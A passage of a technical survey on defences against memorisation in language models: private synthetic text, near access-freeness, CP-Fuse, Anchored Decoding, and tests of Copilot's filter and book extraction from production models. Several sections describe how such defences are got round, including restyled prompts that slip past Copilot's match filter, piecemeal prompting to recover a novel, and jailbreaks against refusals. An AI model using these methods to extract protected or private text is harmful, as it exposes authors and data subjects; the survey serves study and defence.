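Lowering $\rho$ to 1, which makes $\varepsilon$ about 8.4, requires either a temperature of 2 or a batch of 200 documents. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 1 would require either a temperature of about 15, which would ruin the text, or a batch of about 1,500 documents, which would mean running the model 1,500 times for every token.

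The figures also depend on how a change of one document is defined. Amin and colleagues prove their guarantee for adding or removing a document. A removed document contributes zero to the sum instead of the opposite extreme, and the software always divides by the same planned batch size. The sensitivity is then $C/B$, or 0.1 in the example, and the loss over 200 tokens is 1 instead of 4. However, Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025) point out in *InvisibleInk* that the experiments used batches of a fixed size, which this proof does not cover. If the software replaces the removed document with an empty string, the correct sensitivity is $2C/B$.

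### Making thousands of texts

Amin and colleagues generated thousands of synthetic examples, while earlier methods of this kind produced fewer than ten at a reasonable privacy budget. One reason is that their method protects only the token it releases, whereas an earlier method added noise to the whole distribution. They calculate that, for the same privacy loss, the earlier method would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.2 to every probability. Even a model that gave each correct token a probability of 1 would then have less than a 1% chance of writing 30 tokens without an error.

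They also put each document in only one batch. A document can then influence only the text generated from its own batch, so a thousand batches have the same total privacy loss as one. The rule that assigns a document to a batch must not depend on the other documents, so they can assign it by hashing its text. Using the same documents for the whole text also saves computation, because the model can reuse the stored computation for each prompt. The earlier method drew new documents for every token, so it had to process new prompts each time.

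Some tokens, such as the punctuation in a structured record, need no private information. Amin and colleagues therefore also run the model on a public prompt that contains no document. At each step, the software measures how far the public prediction is from the average private one, adds noise to this distance and compares it with a noisy threshold. If the noisy distance is below the threshold, it draws the token from the public prediction. Only tokens drawn from the private logits add to the privacy loss, and the noisy comparisons slightly increase the loss for each of these tokens. In highly structured data, as few as 20% of the tokens had to be drawn from the private logits.

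This helped a great deal when they generated film records in JSON, a structured text format, at ε = 1:

| Method | Temperature | Records produced | Valid JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private tokens only | 2 | 94 | 80.6% |
| Private tokens only | 2.5 | 138 | 4.9% |
| With free public tokens | 2 | 893 | 95.5% |
| With free public tokens | 2.5 | 1,178 | 79.3% |

The synthetic text was also useful as examples in a prompt. At ε = 1, a GPT-3 model with 64 synthetic news items in its prompt classified 78.7% of real test articles correctly. It scored 84.7% with 64 real examples and 24.8% with none. The best private fine-tuning methods still produced better data for training a separate classifier, which takes thousands of examples.

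The operator needs the logits of every token, which commercial services rarely provide. OpenAI's interface once returned the 100 most probable tokens at each step, but returned only five by the time of these experiments.

### InvisibleInk: clipping only what the documents add

Most of what a logit expresses is ordinary knowledge of language, such as which words can follow "the". The model has this knowledge without seeing any private document, so clipping the whole logit spends privacy budget on something that is not private. InvisibleInk clips only the difference between the logits with a document and the logits without one:

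$$\bar u = u_{\text{pub}} + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\mathrm{clip}_C\big(u_i - u_{\text{pub}}\big)$$

Suppose that one patient's document raises the logit of "fever" from a public value of 12 to 12.6, and the logit of the patient's surname from a public value of −3 to 14. With $C = 1$, the method keeps the increase of 0.6 for "fever" but cuts the surname's increase from 17 to 1. In a batch of ten, this document then raises the surname's averaged logit by only 0.1.

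The public logits depend only on the instruction and the tokens generated so far. The privacy accounting already includes the loss from generating those tokens, so using them again adds none. Replacing a document with an empty string makes the difference between its logits and the public logits zero, which changes the average by at most $C/B$. This sensitivity is half that of clipping whole logits.

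The differences are also much smaller than the logits. In a sample of medical text, Vinod and colleagues found that $C \approx 1$ left more than 95% of the differences unchanged, while clipping whole logits needed $C \approx 8$. With $C = 1$, ten documents and a temperature of 1, the privacy loss over 200 tokens is $\rho = 1$, or an ε of about 8.4. In the example that clipped whole logits, 100 documents gave an ε of 18.9.

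The operator can fix the guarantee in advance by choosing the budget, the maximum length and the number of documents, and setting $C = B\tau\sqrt{2\rho/T}$. But when public tokens use none of the budget, the operator has to estimate how many tokens will be private. If the budget is very small, $C$ approaches zero and InvisibleInk's output is close to what the model would generate without the documents. The text stays readable but contains almost nothing from the private data.

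### Choosing the top-k tokens from public logits

Top-k sampling would make the text more coherent. But as with uniform mixing, the list of allowed tokens must not depend on the private data, so choosing the k tokens from private logits would break the guarantee.

InvisibleInk chooses the list from the public logits instead, keeping every token whose public logit is no more than $2C/B$ below that of the k-th ranked token. A single document can raise a token's logit by $C/B$ and lower the cut-off by the same amount, so this margin includes every token that any one document could bring into the top k. In the experiments, it added only about ten tokens to the list. Choosing the list causes no privacy loss because it doesn't use the private logits.

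The list can still leave out a word whose logit every document raises. With a public cut-off of 5, $C = 1$ and $B = 10$, the enlarged list includes tokens with public logits down to 4.8. If a drug name has a public logit of 4.5 and all ten documents raise it by 1, its combined logit is 5.5, but it is not on the list, so it cannot appear.

### Results on medical, legal and commercial text

Vinod and colleagues tested InvisibleInk on hospital discharge summaries, cases from the European Court of Human Rights and Yelp reviews of businesses. The main generator was TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters. They measured quality with MAUVE, which compares the overall distribution of generated texts with that of real ones and gives 100% if the two are identical. These are the scores for 1,000 synthetic discharge summaries, with a δ of one in a million:

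| Method | Documents per batch | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvisibleInk | 7 | 66.9% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
| InvisibleInk | 31 | 69.2% | 73.5% | 75.0% |
| Amin and colleagues | 63 | No text | No text | 68.9% |
| Amin and colleagues | 127 | No text | 69.5% | 70.1% |

InvisibleInk matched or beat the older method with about an eighth of the computation. "No text" in the table means that the noisy comparisons with the public prediction used up the whole budget. The test favoured the older method because Vinod and colleagues calculated its privacy loss with half the correct sensitivity.

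The benefit from the private documents is small, however. The same model scored 68.6% without any private documents. InvisibleInk improved on that score by 3.4 points with seven documents at ε = 10, and did not improve on it at ε = 1. The older method's best score was 1.5 points above 68.6%, about the size of its margin of error.

Part of InvisibleInk's advantage comes from top-k sampling. With seven documents, ε = 10 and a temperature of 1.1, sampling from the whole vocabulary instead lowered the score from 72% to 65%. At a temperature of 1, sampling from the whole vocabulary scored 70.4%, which is as good as the older method with 127 documents. Clipping the differences therefore accounts for most of the saving in computation.

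Vinod and colleagues trained a classifier on 500 synthetic Yelp reviews to identify both the type of business and the star rating, with 50 classes in all. At ε = 10, it correctly classified 33.0% of real reviews when trained on InvisibleInk's text and 29.4% when trained on text from the older method. InvisibleInk used seven documents per batch, while the older method used 127. The researchers warn that a classifier can do well on poor text by picking up keywords.

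The legal collection had only 1,013 cases, so batches of 127 would give at most eight synthetic texts. The older methods did not work with batches of seven, but InvisibleInk did, which allows more than 100 texts. Vinod and colleagues ran the legal and commercial tests only once each, so small differences in quality in those tests mean little.

### Grouping similar documents and taking the median

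The model's predictions agree little when the documents in a batch are unrelated. If half the reviews in a batch are about dentists and half are about restaurants, the average prediction suits neither. *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (Amin, Avestimehr et al., 2025) therefore groups similar documents into the same batch.

Grouping the private documents directly would leak information, and the private clustering methods they tried found fewer than ten usable groups. They instead found group centres in public Wikipedia text and assigned each private document to the nearest centre. They then counted the documents in each group, adding noise to the counts with an ε of about 0.1, and kept the largest groups.

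They also replaced the average with the median. Suppose a token's logits from five documents are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 9.0. The mean is 3.52, and removing the last document lowers it to 2.15. The median is 2.2, and removing any one document moves it by at most 0.05. The privacy loss is therefore small when the documents give similar logits.

If the logits disagree, the loss can be very large. When half the logits are at $-C$ and half at $C$, removing one document can move the median by $C$, however large the batch. No useful bound holds for every dataset, so the method calculates ε from the actual documents and the generated text. As with AdaPMixED, the operator therefore cannot promise a value of ε beforehand.

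In these tests, MAUVE runs from 0 to 1, and real data scored about 0.87. Absolute MAUVE scores depend on the settings, so these are not comparable with the scores for discharge summaries.

| Method | News articles | Yelp reviews | New York Times articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues' earlier method, ε = 10 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| New prompt and model version, ε = 10 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
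| Clustering added, ε = 10 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Clustering and median | 0.71 (ε = 2.5) | 0.46 (ε = 2.3) | 0.68 (ε = 5.1) |

By far the largest improvement came from putting two documents in each prompt and using a version of the model without instruction training. Clustering added a smaller gain, and using the median left quality about the same. The lower values of ε in the last row describe only these particular runs, whereas the ε of 10 in the other rows holds for any dataset, so the lower values don't necessarily mean a large improvement in privacy. Each reported value is the highest among the batches, and most batches leaked much less.

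### Too little text from 5,000 records

All these methods are hard to use on small collections because they need many documents for each synthetic text. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *SYNBENCH*, tried to reproduce PSYTAR, a set of about 5,100 social media posts about drug side effects, with their implementation of the 2024 method by Amin and colleagues. At a temperature of 1.5, none of the published settings for the noise and threshold produced coherent text. They had to lower the temperature to 0.5, which made each private token use nine times as much of the privacy budget. Their implementation also drew about 90% of the tokens from the private logits, so few tokens used none of the budget. The budget ran out before they had enough text to represent the dataset.

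Amin and colleagues found that $C = 10$ and batches of 250 worked well. With those values, a temperature of 0.5 and an ε of 4, a rough calculation suggests that each batch can produce about 76 private tokens, or about 85 tokens in total. The posts average 19 tokens, so 20 batches would give only about 90 synthetic posts. Larger batches would reduce the privacy loss per token but leave fewer batches. Sun and colleagues conclude that private inference suits only synthetic datasets much smaller than the original.

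Amin and colleagues had a more encouraging result with only 1,024 news articles. Their method produced more useful examples for a prompt than private fine-tuning did. But a prompt needs only a few dozen examples, and news is a familiar subject for a language model.

### Whether later methods solve the problem

InvisibleInk should do better on a dataset like PSYTAR. With batches of seven, an ε of 4, a temperature of 1 and up to 34 tokens per post (enough for 90% of the originals), the formula allows $C \approx 0.86$, close to the value that left most differences unchanged in the medical text. The 5,100 posts would give about 730 synthetic ones, which is eight times as many as the older method would give but a seventh of the original number. Sun and colleagues did not test InvisibleInk, and the closest evidence that it works on a small collection is InvisibleInk's legal experiment.

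Clustering with the median is less promising here. Its tests used collections of more than 100,000 documents and batches of at least 128. Dividing 5,100 posts into 60 groups would leave an average of 85 per group, too few to fill even the smallest batch tested.

*Privacy-Aware In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (Bhusal, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) proposes another private prediction method for synthetic text, with worst-case bounds on what leaks from the prompt. EPSVec (2026) calculates a single vector that captures how the private documents differ from public text, makes that vector private once, and adds it to the model's internal activations during generation. The operator can then generate any amount of text with no further privacy loss, but needs access to the model's internals.

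When Sun and colleagues tested EPSVec on PSYTAR, its output was of poor quality. At ε = 4, the best classifier trained on that output scored 51.5 out of 100, compared with 82.1 for one trained on real posts and 41.8 for always guessing the most common label. The output's MAUVE score was at most 0.08 at any privacy budget, even without privacy protection, while two samples of real posts scored 0.99 against each other.

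AUG-PE did better, with a classifier score of 61.3. It generates candidate texts, counts how many private documents are most similar to each one, adds noise to the counts, and has the model write variations on the candidates with the highest noisy counts. It needs only text from the model, so a customer of a commercial service could use it. But an estimated 9.5% of the PSYTAR posts also appear in a public web collection similar to the model's training data, which may have raised the score.

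To measure that effect, Sun and colleagues used OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They privately fine-tuned it on sets of 4,000 sentences from cancer research and varied how many the model had already seen in training. Having seen all of the sentences rather than none closed a further 1.3 to 3.4% of the gap between random guessing and a classifier trained on real data. Vinod and colleagues chose the discharge summaries partly to avoid this problem, because the licence for those records forbids using them to train general-purpose models.

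## Proofs and tests of staying close to a safe model

Differential privacy hides whether a record was in the training data at all, which takes a lot of noise or a lot of documents. A publisher who wants to stop a model from reproducing a novel needs a weaker guarantee, because everyone may know that the novel was in the training data as long as the model does not reproduce it. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposed such a guarantee, near access-freeness, which limits how far a model's outputs can stray from those of a safe model that never had access to the protected work.

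### The definition and its worst-case bound

For each protected work $C$, let $\mathrm{safe}_C$ be a model trained without $C$. A model $p$ is near access-free with budget $K$ if, for every prompt $x$ and every protected work,

$$\Delta\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\mathrm{safe}_C(\cdot\mid x)\big) \le K$$

The divergence $\Delta$ is a matter of choice. The strictest option that Vyas and colleagues use is the largest log ratio between the two models over all possible outputs. Every output is then at most $e^K$ times as likely as under the safe model. Adding up the outputs in any set $E$ gives

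$$p(E\mid x) \le e^{K}\,\mathrm{safe}_C(E\mid x)$$

The original paper measures $K$ in bits and writes $2^K$, and one bit is about 0.69 of the units used here.

Suppose the safe model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of about 5%, and so the whole passage a probability of about $e^{-150}$. A budget of 100 caps the passage's probability at $e^{-50}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, which is too low for any attacker to see the passage through repeated attempts. A budget of 200 gives a cap of $e^{50}$, which has no effect because it is above 1. Whether a budget is large or small therefore depends on the probability the safe model gives the text.

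The set $E$ can include every output that resembles the passage, so the bound also covers near copies that an exact-match filter would miss. But the bound is higher for near copies, because the safe model is more likely to produce some near copy than the exact text.

### Why an average-case budget is weaker

Most methods for text use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which averages the log ratio over the model's own outputs:

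$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,s) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{s(y)}$$

The average can be low even when one ratio is very large. A model that recites the 50-token passage half the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the safe model has a KL divergence of about 74, so it stays within a budget of 100. Even a KL budget of 1 would let such a model recite the passage in about 0.7% of attempts, whereas a worst-case budget of 1 would cap the probability at $e^{-149}$.

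Vyas and colleagues prove a cap for the KL version, but only for models whose log ratio stays near its average on almost every output. The model in the example does not meet this condition, because its log ratio is about 149 for the copy and slightly below zero for nearly every other output.

### Combining two models

Vyas and colleagues also show how to turn any training method into one that satisfies the definition. The developer splits the data so that each protected work is in only one half, then trains a model on each half. Whatever the work, one of the two models has never seen it. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two probabilities, rescaled to sum to one:

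$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\min\{q_1(y\mid x),\,q_2(y\mid x)\}}{Z(x)}$$

Suppose each model outputs a work from its own half 50% of the time and otherwise produces the same ordinary text. Neither model can output the other's work, so the minimum is zero for both works and only the ordinary text remains. Rescaling doubles that text's probability, which uses a budget of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. In general the budget is $-\ln Z(x)$, which is small when the two models mostly agree on a prompt.

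A variant draws complete outputs from an ordinary model and rejects any whose probability under that model is too far above its probability under either of the models trained on half the data. The researchers tested it on diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, to which they had added many copies of two images. With a threshold of 500 bits, the method rejected 3.5% of the outputs, and none of 2,000 accepted pictures was a copy. That threshold allows a large increase in probability, but the researchers estimate that a good model gives a typical picture of this kind a probability of around $2^{-7680}$, so the probability of an exact copy is still capped below $2^{-7000}$. This calculation does not cover near copies.

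### CP-Fuse and its separation assumption

Nobody can compare two language models on every possible text, so in practice the software combines them one token at a time. The simplest way is to take an equally weighted geometric mean of their probabilities, which Vyas and colleagues tested on small models. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either model alone, but this does not show that it copied less.

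Suppose model A has memorised a passage and gives its next token a 99% probability, while model B gives it 5%. If both models divide the rest among the other tokens in the same proportions, the geometric mean gives the memorised token about 70%. The same thing happens at the next token, because the method ignores what it has already copied.

CP-Fuse, which Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) describe in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, keeps track of the text so far. At each step it computes a total for each model $i$ and chooses the distribution $p$ that makes the larger total as small as possible:

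$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_i) + \log\frac{p(\text{text so far})}{q_i(\text{text so far})}$$

The solution is again a geometric mean, but its weights change from token to token. If the text so far is much more likely under A than under B, the weight moves to B. In the example, after two copied tokens, CP-Fuse ignores A and draws the next token from B alone. Abad and colleagues prove that after each step, either the expected log-probability of the text is equal under both models, or the step has used only the model that gave the text so far the lower probability.

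To test CP-Fuse, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and the code model StarCoder 7B for 50 passes over separate sets of 3,000 examples. On the 5% of stories with the most copying, a Llama model reproduced runs averaging 1,316 characters from its own set and 23 from the other. Overall, CP-Fuse reduced copying by a factor of more than 25.

The test met the method's main assumption, that no protected text is in both training sets. If a passage were in both, both models would learn it, and balancing them would not stop the copy. Real data is much harder to separate, since an email may be in several mailboxes and a popular novel is quoted all over the web. Vyas and colleagues point out that if a work appears in at most $m$ items, splitting the data into $m+1$ parts leaves at least one part without it. For a text that appears in 20 items, this would mean training 21 models, each on a small share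 of the data.

### How Anchored Decoding works

Anchored Decoding, by He and colleagues, needs no such split. It pairs a strong, risky model with a weaker, safe one, and neither has to be modified. For the safe model, the researchers trained TinyComma 1.8B on 169.5 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. They gave it the same vocabulary as Llama 3.1 because the method compares the two models token by token. A slower version compares them byte by byte and works with any two vocabularies.

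At each step, the method looks for the distribution closest to the risky model that stays within a KL budget $k_t$ of the safe one. The answer is a weighted geometric mean:

$$p_t(y) \propto p_{\text{safe}}(y)^{1-w}\;p_{\text{risky}}(y)^{w}$$

The software finds the largest weight $w$ that the budget allows. If the budget is zero, $w$ is 0 and the text comes only from the safe model. When the two models' predictions are already close enough, $w$ is 1 and the text comes only from the risky model.

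He and colleagues also derive a worst-case version, which simply stops any token from exceeding $e^{k_t}$ times its safe probability. The table shows what each version does to a memorised token that has a probability of 99% under the risky model and 5% under the safe one:

| Budget for this token | Probability, KL version | Probability, worst-case version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 8% |
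| 1.5 | 70% | 22% |
| 3 | 99% | 99% |

The same budget allows the probability of a rare but correct word to rise by just as much. The method cannot distinguish a memorised sentence from an obscure fact that only the larger model has learned. In tests on biographies, it recovered facts about little-known people more slowly as the budget grew.

### Saving budget and charging for suspicious prompts

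The two models agree on many tokens, and a fixed allowance would go to waste there. Anchored Decoding therefore saves what it does not use. If the operator sets an average of $k$ per token, the budget at step $t$, counting from zero, is

$$k_t = \max\big(0,\;(t+1)k - \text{budget spent so far} - d\big)$$

where $d$ is an initial deduction that depends on the prompt.

To compute $d$, the software compares each prompt token's probability under the two models and averages the five largest log ratios in the risky model's favour. The opening of a famous novel contains several tokens that are probable only under the risky model, so its deduction is large. With $k = 1.5$ and a deduction of 5.7, the safe model alone writes the first three tokens. Intervening here is useful because the researchers found that copying mostly begins early in the output, and a continuation that starts differently is less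 likely to return to the original.

Both features improved the balance between copying and quality in separate tests. However, saving can let memorised text through later. If $k$ is 1.5 and the first 20 tokens use 0.5 each, the method has saved enough for the next 14 memorised tokens to appear at their full 99% probability, and 14 tokens are enough for a phone number.

### The head-to-head test

He and colleagues compared Anchored Decoding with five other defences on passages from 16 copyrighted novels. They paired each of two safe models with each of three risky ones. They combined six measures of exact and near copying into one score, the share of the gap between the risky and safe models that a defence closed. For example, the longest run of words shared with the original averaged 10.7 words for the risky model Llama 3.1 70B without protection and 1.7 for the safe model TinyComma. A defence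 that cut the average to 3.9 words would close 75% of the gap on that measure.

They then asked how good each defence's output was at settings that closed at least 75% of the gap. Factuality is the share of claims in generated biographies that web search results supported. Fluency is a score from 1 to 5 given by a language model to continuations of the novels. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B with TinyComma 1.8B:

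| Method | Factuality | Fluency | Time per token, relative to Llama alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, no protection | 0.52 | 4.04 | 1.0 |
| TinyComma 1.8B alone | 0.09 | 3.02 | – |
| MemFree | 0.37 | 3.18 | 1.0 |
| Reversed context-aware decoding | 0.37 | 3.38 | 2.0 |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.21 | 1.3 |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.77 | 1.3 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 | 1.1 |

Anchored Decoding matched the unprotected model on both measures and was only about 10% slower. For the other five pairs, it had the highest factuality and fluency of the defences that passed, though its lead over TokenSwap in factuality was as small as 0.03. MemFree reached the 75% mark for only one pair, reversed context-aware decoding for four, TokenSwap for five and CP-Fuse for all six. A system prompt asking the model not to reproduce copyrighted text never reached the mark. The byte-level version was slower,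 taking 1.5 times as long as Llama alone and about 3.6 seconds to produce its first byte.

The comparison favours Anchored Decoding. The table shows each method's best scores among the settings that passed, and Anchored Decoding had eleven settings to choose from. MemFree and reversed context-aware decoding had five each, of which only the strictest passed, while TokenSwap and CP-Fuse had one each. TokenSwap and CP-Fuse also removed more copying than the test required, which is harder than barely passing. On the published measures, CP-Fuse closed about 97% of the gap and TokenSwap more than 90%. CP-Fuse was further disadvantaged because it assumes two models of similar quality, and here it had to balance Llama against a model a fortieth of its size. However, the researchers found that Anchored Decoding still offered the best trade-off for every pair across the full range of settings.

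Other tests support the quality results. At a budget of 1.5 per token, Anchored Decoding solved 48.8% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt, compared with 50.6% for Llama and 1.8% for TinyComma. It also gave the best trade-off on 560 *New York Times* articles.

The worst-case version retained more fluency than the KL version but less factuality. It would suit an operator who cares more about the guarantee than about obscure facts.

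### What the budgets in the test guarantee

He and colleagues describe a budget of 1.5 per token as representative of the settings that passed. Over the 200 tokens they allowed, this adds up to a worst-case budget of 300, which lets an output become $10^{130}$ times as likely as under the safe model.

That can still be a strong guarantee against a long copy. If the safe model gives every token about 5%, a 200-token passage has a probability of $e^{-600}$ under that model, and the cap is $e^{-300}$. The 50-token passage with a probability of $e^{-150}$ is a harder case because its protection depends on where it appears. If it starts the output, the method can have used at most 75 by the end of the passage, so the worst-case version caps its probability at $e^{-75}$. If it comes after 150 ordinary tokens that used 0.5 each, 225 is available, which is more than 150, so there is no cap.

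The KL version, which produced the results in the table, has a weaker theorem. With a budget of 75, the definition alone would permit a model that recites the 50-token passage half the time. Anchored Decoding cannot recite it that often at the start, because it enforces its limit at every token of every output. If it uses the budget evenly, at 1.5 per token, each token of the passage has a probability of 70% and the whole passage has a probability of about 2 in 100 million. After 150 ordinary tokens, though, the unused budget is enough to cover the whole passage. If the risky model gives each token of the passage a probability of 99%, the passage then appears 61% of the time, as often as with no defence.

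The head-to-head test would have missed some copying of this kind because the researchers scored the word-based measures on only the first 100 words of outputs that could run to about 150. An operator who generates long documents should test the later pages separately or limit how much budget the method can save.

Large budgets also fail in practice. In one example, the researchers gave Llama the opening lines of Donna Tartt's *The Goldfinch*. With budgets of up to 10 per token, the model wrote a new continuation. At 15 it reproduced the next lines of the novel, as it did without protection. The evidence for a budget of 1.5 comes mostly from measurements of copying, since the theorem would also allow much worse results.

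### Cohen's critique

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still let a user recover its training data word for word. One proof uses many prompts and a safe model that answers each of them with a random bit, 0 or 1. The protected model does the same, except that when a user asks for a particular bit of the training data, such as bit 500, it gives the correct bit with a probability of 53.6% instead of 50%. This uses a worst-case budget of only 0.07. A user who asks 4,000 times and takes the more common answer will be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. Doing this for every bit recovers the whole dataset, although no single answer resembles any protected work.

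The other proof applies to the method that takes the smaller of two probabilities, and it uses a single prompt that describes a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect. Suppose the training procedure adds a lookup table from descriptions to works. Given the right description, the model trained on the work returns it with probability 1 and gives every other text a probability of 0. The other model, trained without the work, gives it a probability of, say, $e^{-150}$. The smaller of the two probabilities is therefore zero for every text except the work, and rescaling raises the work's probability from $e^{-150}$ to 1. The theorem still holds, because the budget for this prompt is 150, but it does not protect the work.

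Nobody would deliberately build either model. Cohen uses them to criticise the definition, arguing that a definition of copyright protection should exclude models that output training data to users who have never seen it. Cohen also accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in many natural settings.

The two proofs affect Anchored Decoding differently. Its budget is the same for every prompt, so a small worst-case budget would defeat the lookup table. But each prompt gets a new budget, so a user could ask for a novel a few lines at a time, pasting the correct text so far into each prompt. Only the initial deduction would change in response. An operator could reduce the risk by limiting the number of queries or by applying one budget to all of a user's requests, as private prediction does.

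There is some experimental evidence that repeated prompting works. Cohen describes an attack called VA3, by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, which reliably made a protected image generator copy a chosen picture. Their version of the defence differed from the one Vyas and colleagues published, so the result is only suggestive.

### Legal and practical objections

Other critics object on legal grounds. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that it is no defence to say that you would have copied the work from somewhere else anyway. Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that guarantees of this kind are too strict because they restrict uses that the law allows, such as fair use and copying from the public domain. They also argue that the guarantees are too lenient because they fail when many items in the training data contain the same protected expression.

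Cohen agrees with these limits but replies that nobody proposes to replace copyright law with a formula. A condition that is too strict can still be useful if meeting it is enough to prevent infringement, but meeting one that is too lenient is not enough. Vyas et al. also say that their work cannot guarantee against infringement in every setting, and they leave open whether courts will accept the definition. He et al. warn against drawing any legal conclusions from their own work.

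Cohen proposes a different guarantee, named after the clean rooms in which engineers build a compatible product without seeing the original. It considers everything a user does with the model, including many prompts. If the user would be very unlikely to copy a work with a model trained without it, the user must also be unlikely to copy it with the real model. Differentially private training provides this if each protected work has influenced at most one item in the training data. Ignoring $\delta$, the chance of copying is at most about

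$$e^{\varepsilon} N \beta$$

where $N$ is the number of protected works in the data and $\beta$ is the user's chance of copying in the clean room. With $\varepsilon = 5$, 20,000 works and a $\beta$ of one in a billion, the limit is about 0.3%.

This guarantee is also hard to use. No one can check a user's $\beta$, and Cohen considers it hopeless to prepare data this carefully for training a large model from scratch. Such preparation might be feasible for fine-tuning on tens of thousands of items.

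### When the safe model has seen the text

All these bounds limit the protected model's probability of producing a passage to a multiple of the safe model's probability. If the safe model reproduces a passage half the time, even a budget of 0.7 allows the protected model to reproduce it every time. Openly licensed blog posts and forums quote famous books, so a safe model can learn protected lines without seeing the books. He and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though their safe models copied very little from the novels in the test.

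This failure is also hard to notice because Anchored Decoding detects memorised text by looking for tokens that are likely under the risky model but unlikely under the safe one. If both models have memorised a passage, the method deducts little or nothing for the prompt, and copying the passage uses hardly any of the budget.

A model that is safe for copyright may not be safe for privacy. Public-domain court records and openly licensed web pages can contain names, addresses and medical details. A hospital would need a safe model trained without its patients' records or copies of them, and using openly licensed training data does not ensure that.

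Text in the prompt creates a similar problem. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes in a protected text and asks the model to print it. The safe model will print it too, so the definition allows this. They consider this reasonable for copyright, because a word processor also reproduces what its user pastes. However, the definition would give no protection to private examples that an operator has placed in a prompt. The operator could show those examples only to the risky model, but He and colleagues did not test this.

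### How the guarantee differs from differential privacy

Both kinds of guarantee compare a model with one that lacked some of the data, and both have a budget. But a budget that works for novels can be far too large for personal facts. If the safe model gives a particular diagnosis a 1% chance, a worst-case budget of 4.6 lets the protected model raise that to about 100%. Vyas and colleagues likewise note that a leak of a few bits can seriously harm a patient, while copyright protects only longer stretches of original expression.

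Near access-freeness also limits only how much more likely an output can become, so a model could satisfy it and still never produce a sentence that the safe model often writes. An attacker who noticed the omission could conclude that the sentence was on the protected list. Differential privacy limits changes in both directions, so it also restricts this kind of membership inference.

Near access-freeness needs no added noise, and the operator can apply it to a trained model without having the training data. That makes it practical for a company that wants to stop a large commercial model from reproducing text from books. As with other sampling-time defences, the company has to keep the weights private.

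## Observations of deployed products

Outsiders who test a commercial product usually see only the text it returns, whereas researchers who test a defence in the laboratory know how it works and can switch it off for comparison. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, is a partial exception because GitHub publicly describes the product's output filter and lets many users turn it on or off.

### GitHub Copilot's filter

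In June 2022, GitHub introduced an option to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring whitespace, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). This minimum is about three or four lines of code, so a copied password or email address is too short to trigger the filter by itself.

Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot with this option on. Copilot stopped partway through a well-known function from the video game Quake, but completed it when the code in the prompt followed a different style. Some near copies got through without any attempt to evade the filter. When the prompt was a passage that appears many times in the Pile, Copilot sometimes continued it with misspelt words, changed capitals or other small errors, much as models running MemFree do. One copy passed with only its whitespace changed, although GitHub stated in its documentation that the filter ignored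 whitespace. The researchers suspect that the model had replaced tabs with spaces. They chose these examples by hand and did not report how often the filter let near copies through.

GitHub (2023) announced an updated filter that compares a suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in total, with an index of all the public code on GitHub.com. Users can either block matches or allow them and see which repositories contain the same code.

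GitHub's current documentation describes the same comparison and lists its limits. The index leaves out private repositories and code published outside GitHub. GitHub refreshes it every few months, so it may also lack new code and code from repositories that their owners deleted before the last refresh. The missing deleted code matters for privacy because a developer may delete a repository that contains a password. A model trained on the old copy may still have memorised the password, but the filter may have nothing to compare it with.

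GitHub also says that matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. This figure does not measure memorisation, because some matches are code that many programmers would write independently, such as FizzBuzz, the beginner's exercise that GitHub tells users to request to check that the feature works. The figure also leaves out near copies that the comparison misses, and it covers ordinary use, not deliberate attempts at extraction.

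Some Copilot products cannot block matches, including the coding agent, which works on tasks in the background. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the agent keeps matching code even when the user's policy is set to block it, and highlights the match in the session log with a link to the original. This helps a company that needs to check a licence, but it would not protect a person whose details appeared in the code, because the user would already have seen them.

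GitHub once promised to cover customers' legal costs only if they used the blocking option. It later extended the promise, under certain conditions, to business customers who allow matches and receive references. The filter seems designed mainly to address copyright and licensing.

### Extracting books from four production models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether commercial models would reproduce long stretches of books. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, the researchers tried 13 books, 11 of them under copyright in the United States, on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They used the companies' APIs and could not see token probabilities. They gave each model a short opening from a book and then repeatedly asked it to continue, without supplying more of the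 text.

Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. Software finds runs of words that match the book and joins runs separated by at most two words. It discards anything shorter than 20 words, then joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. Only the matching words count:

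$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{\text{matching words in the remaining passages}}{\text{words in the book}}$$

If a model copies 150 words in a row but changes one in the middle, the measure counts 149. If it copies four runs of 60 words with 30 non-matching words between runs, the measure counts none. A copy with a small change every ten tokens could pass MemFree but would probably still count, because the gaps are so short. The measure would not count a leaked address or phone number.

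These results are for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost excludes finding a jailbreak, which is a prompt altered to get past a model's refusals.

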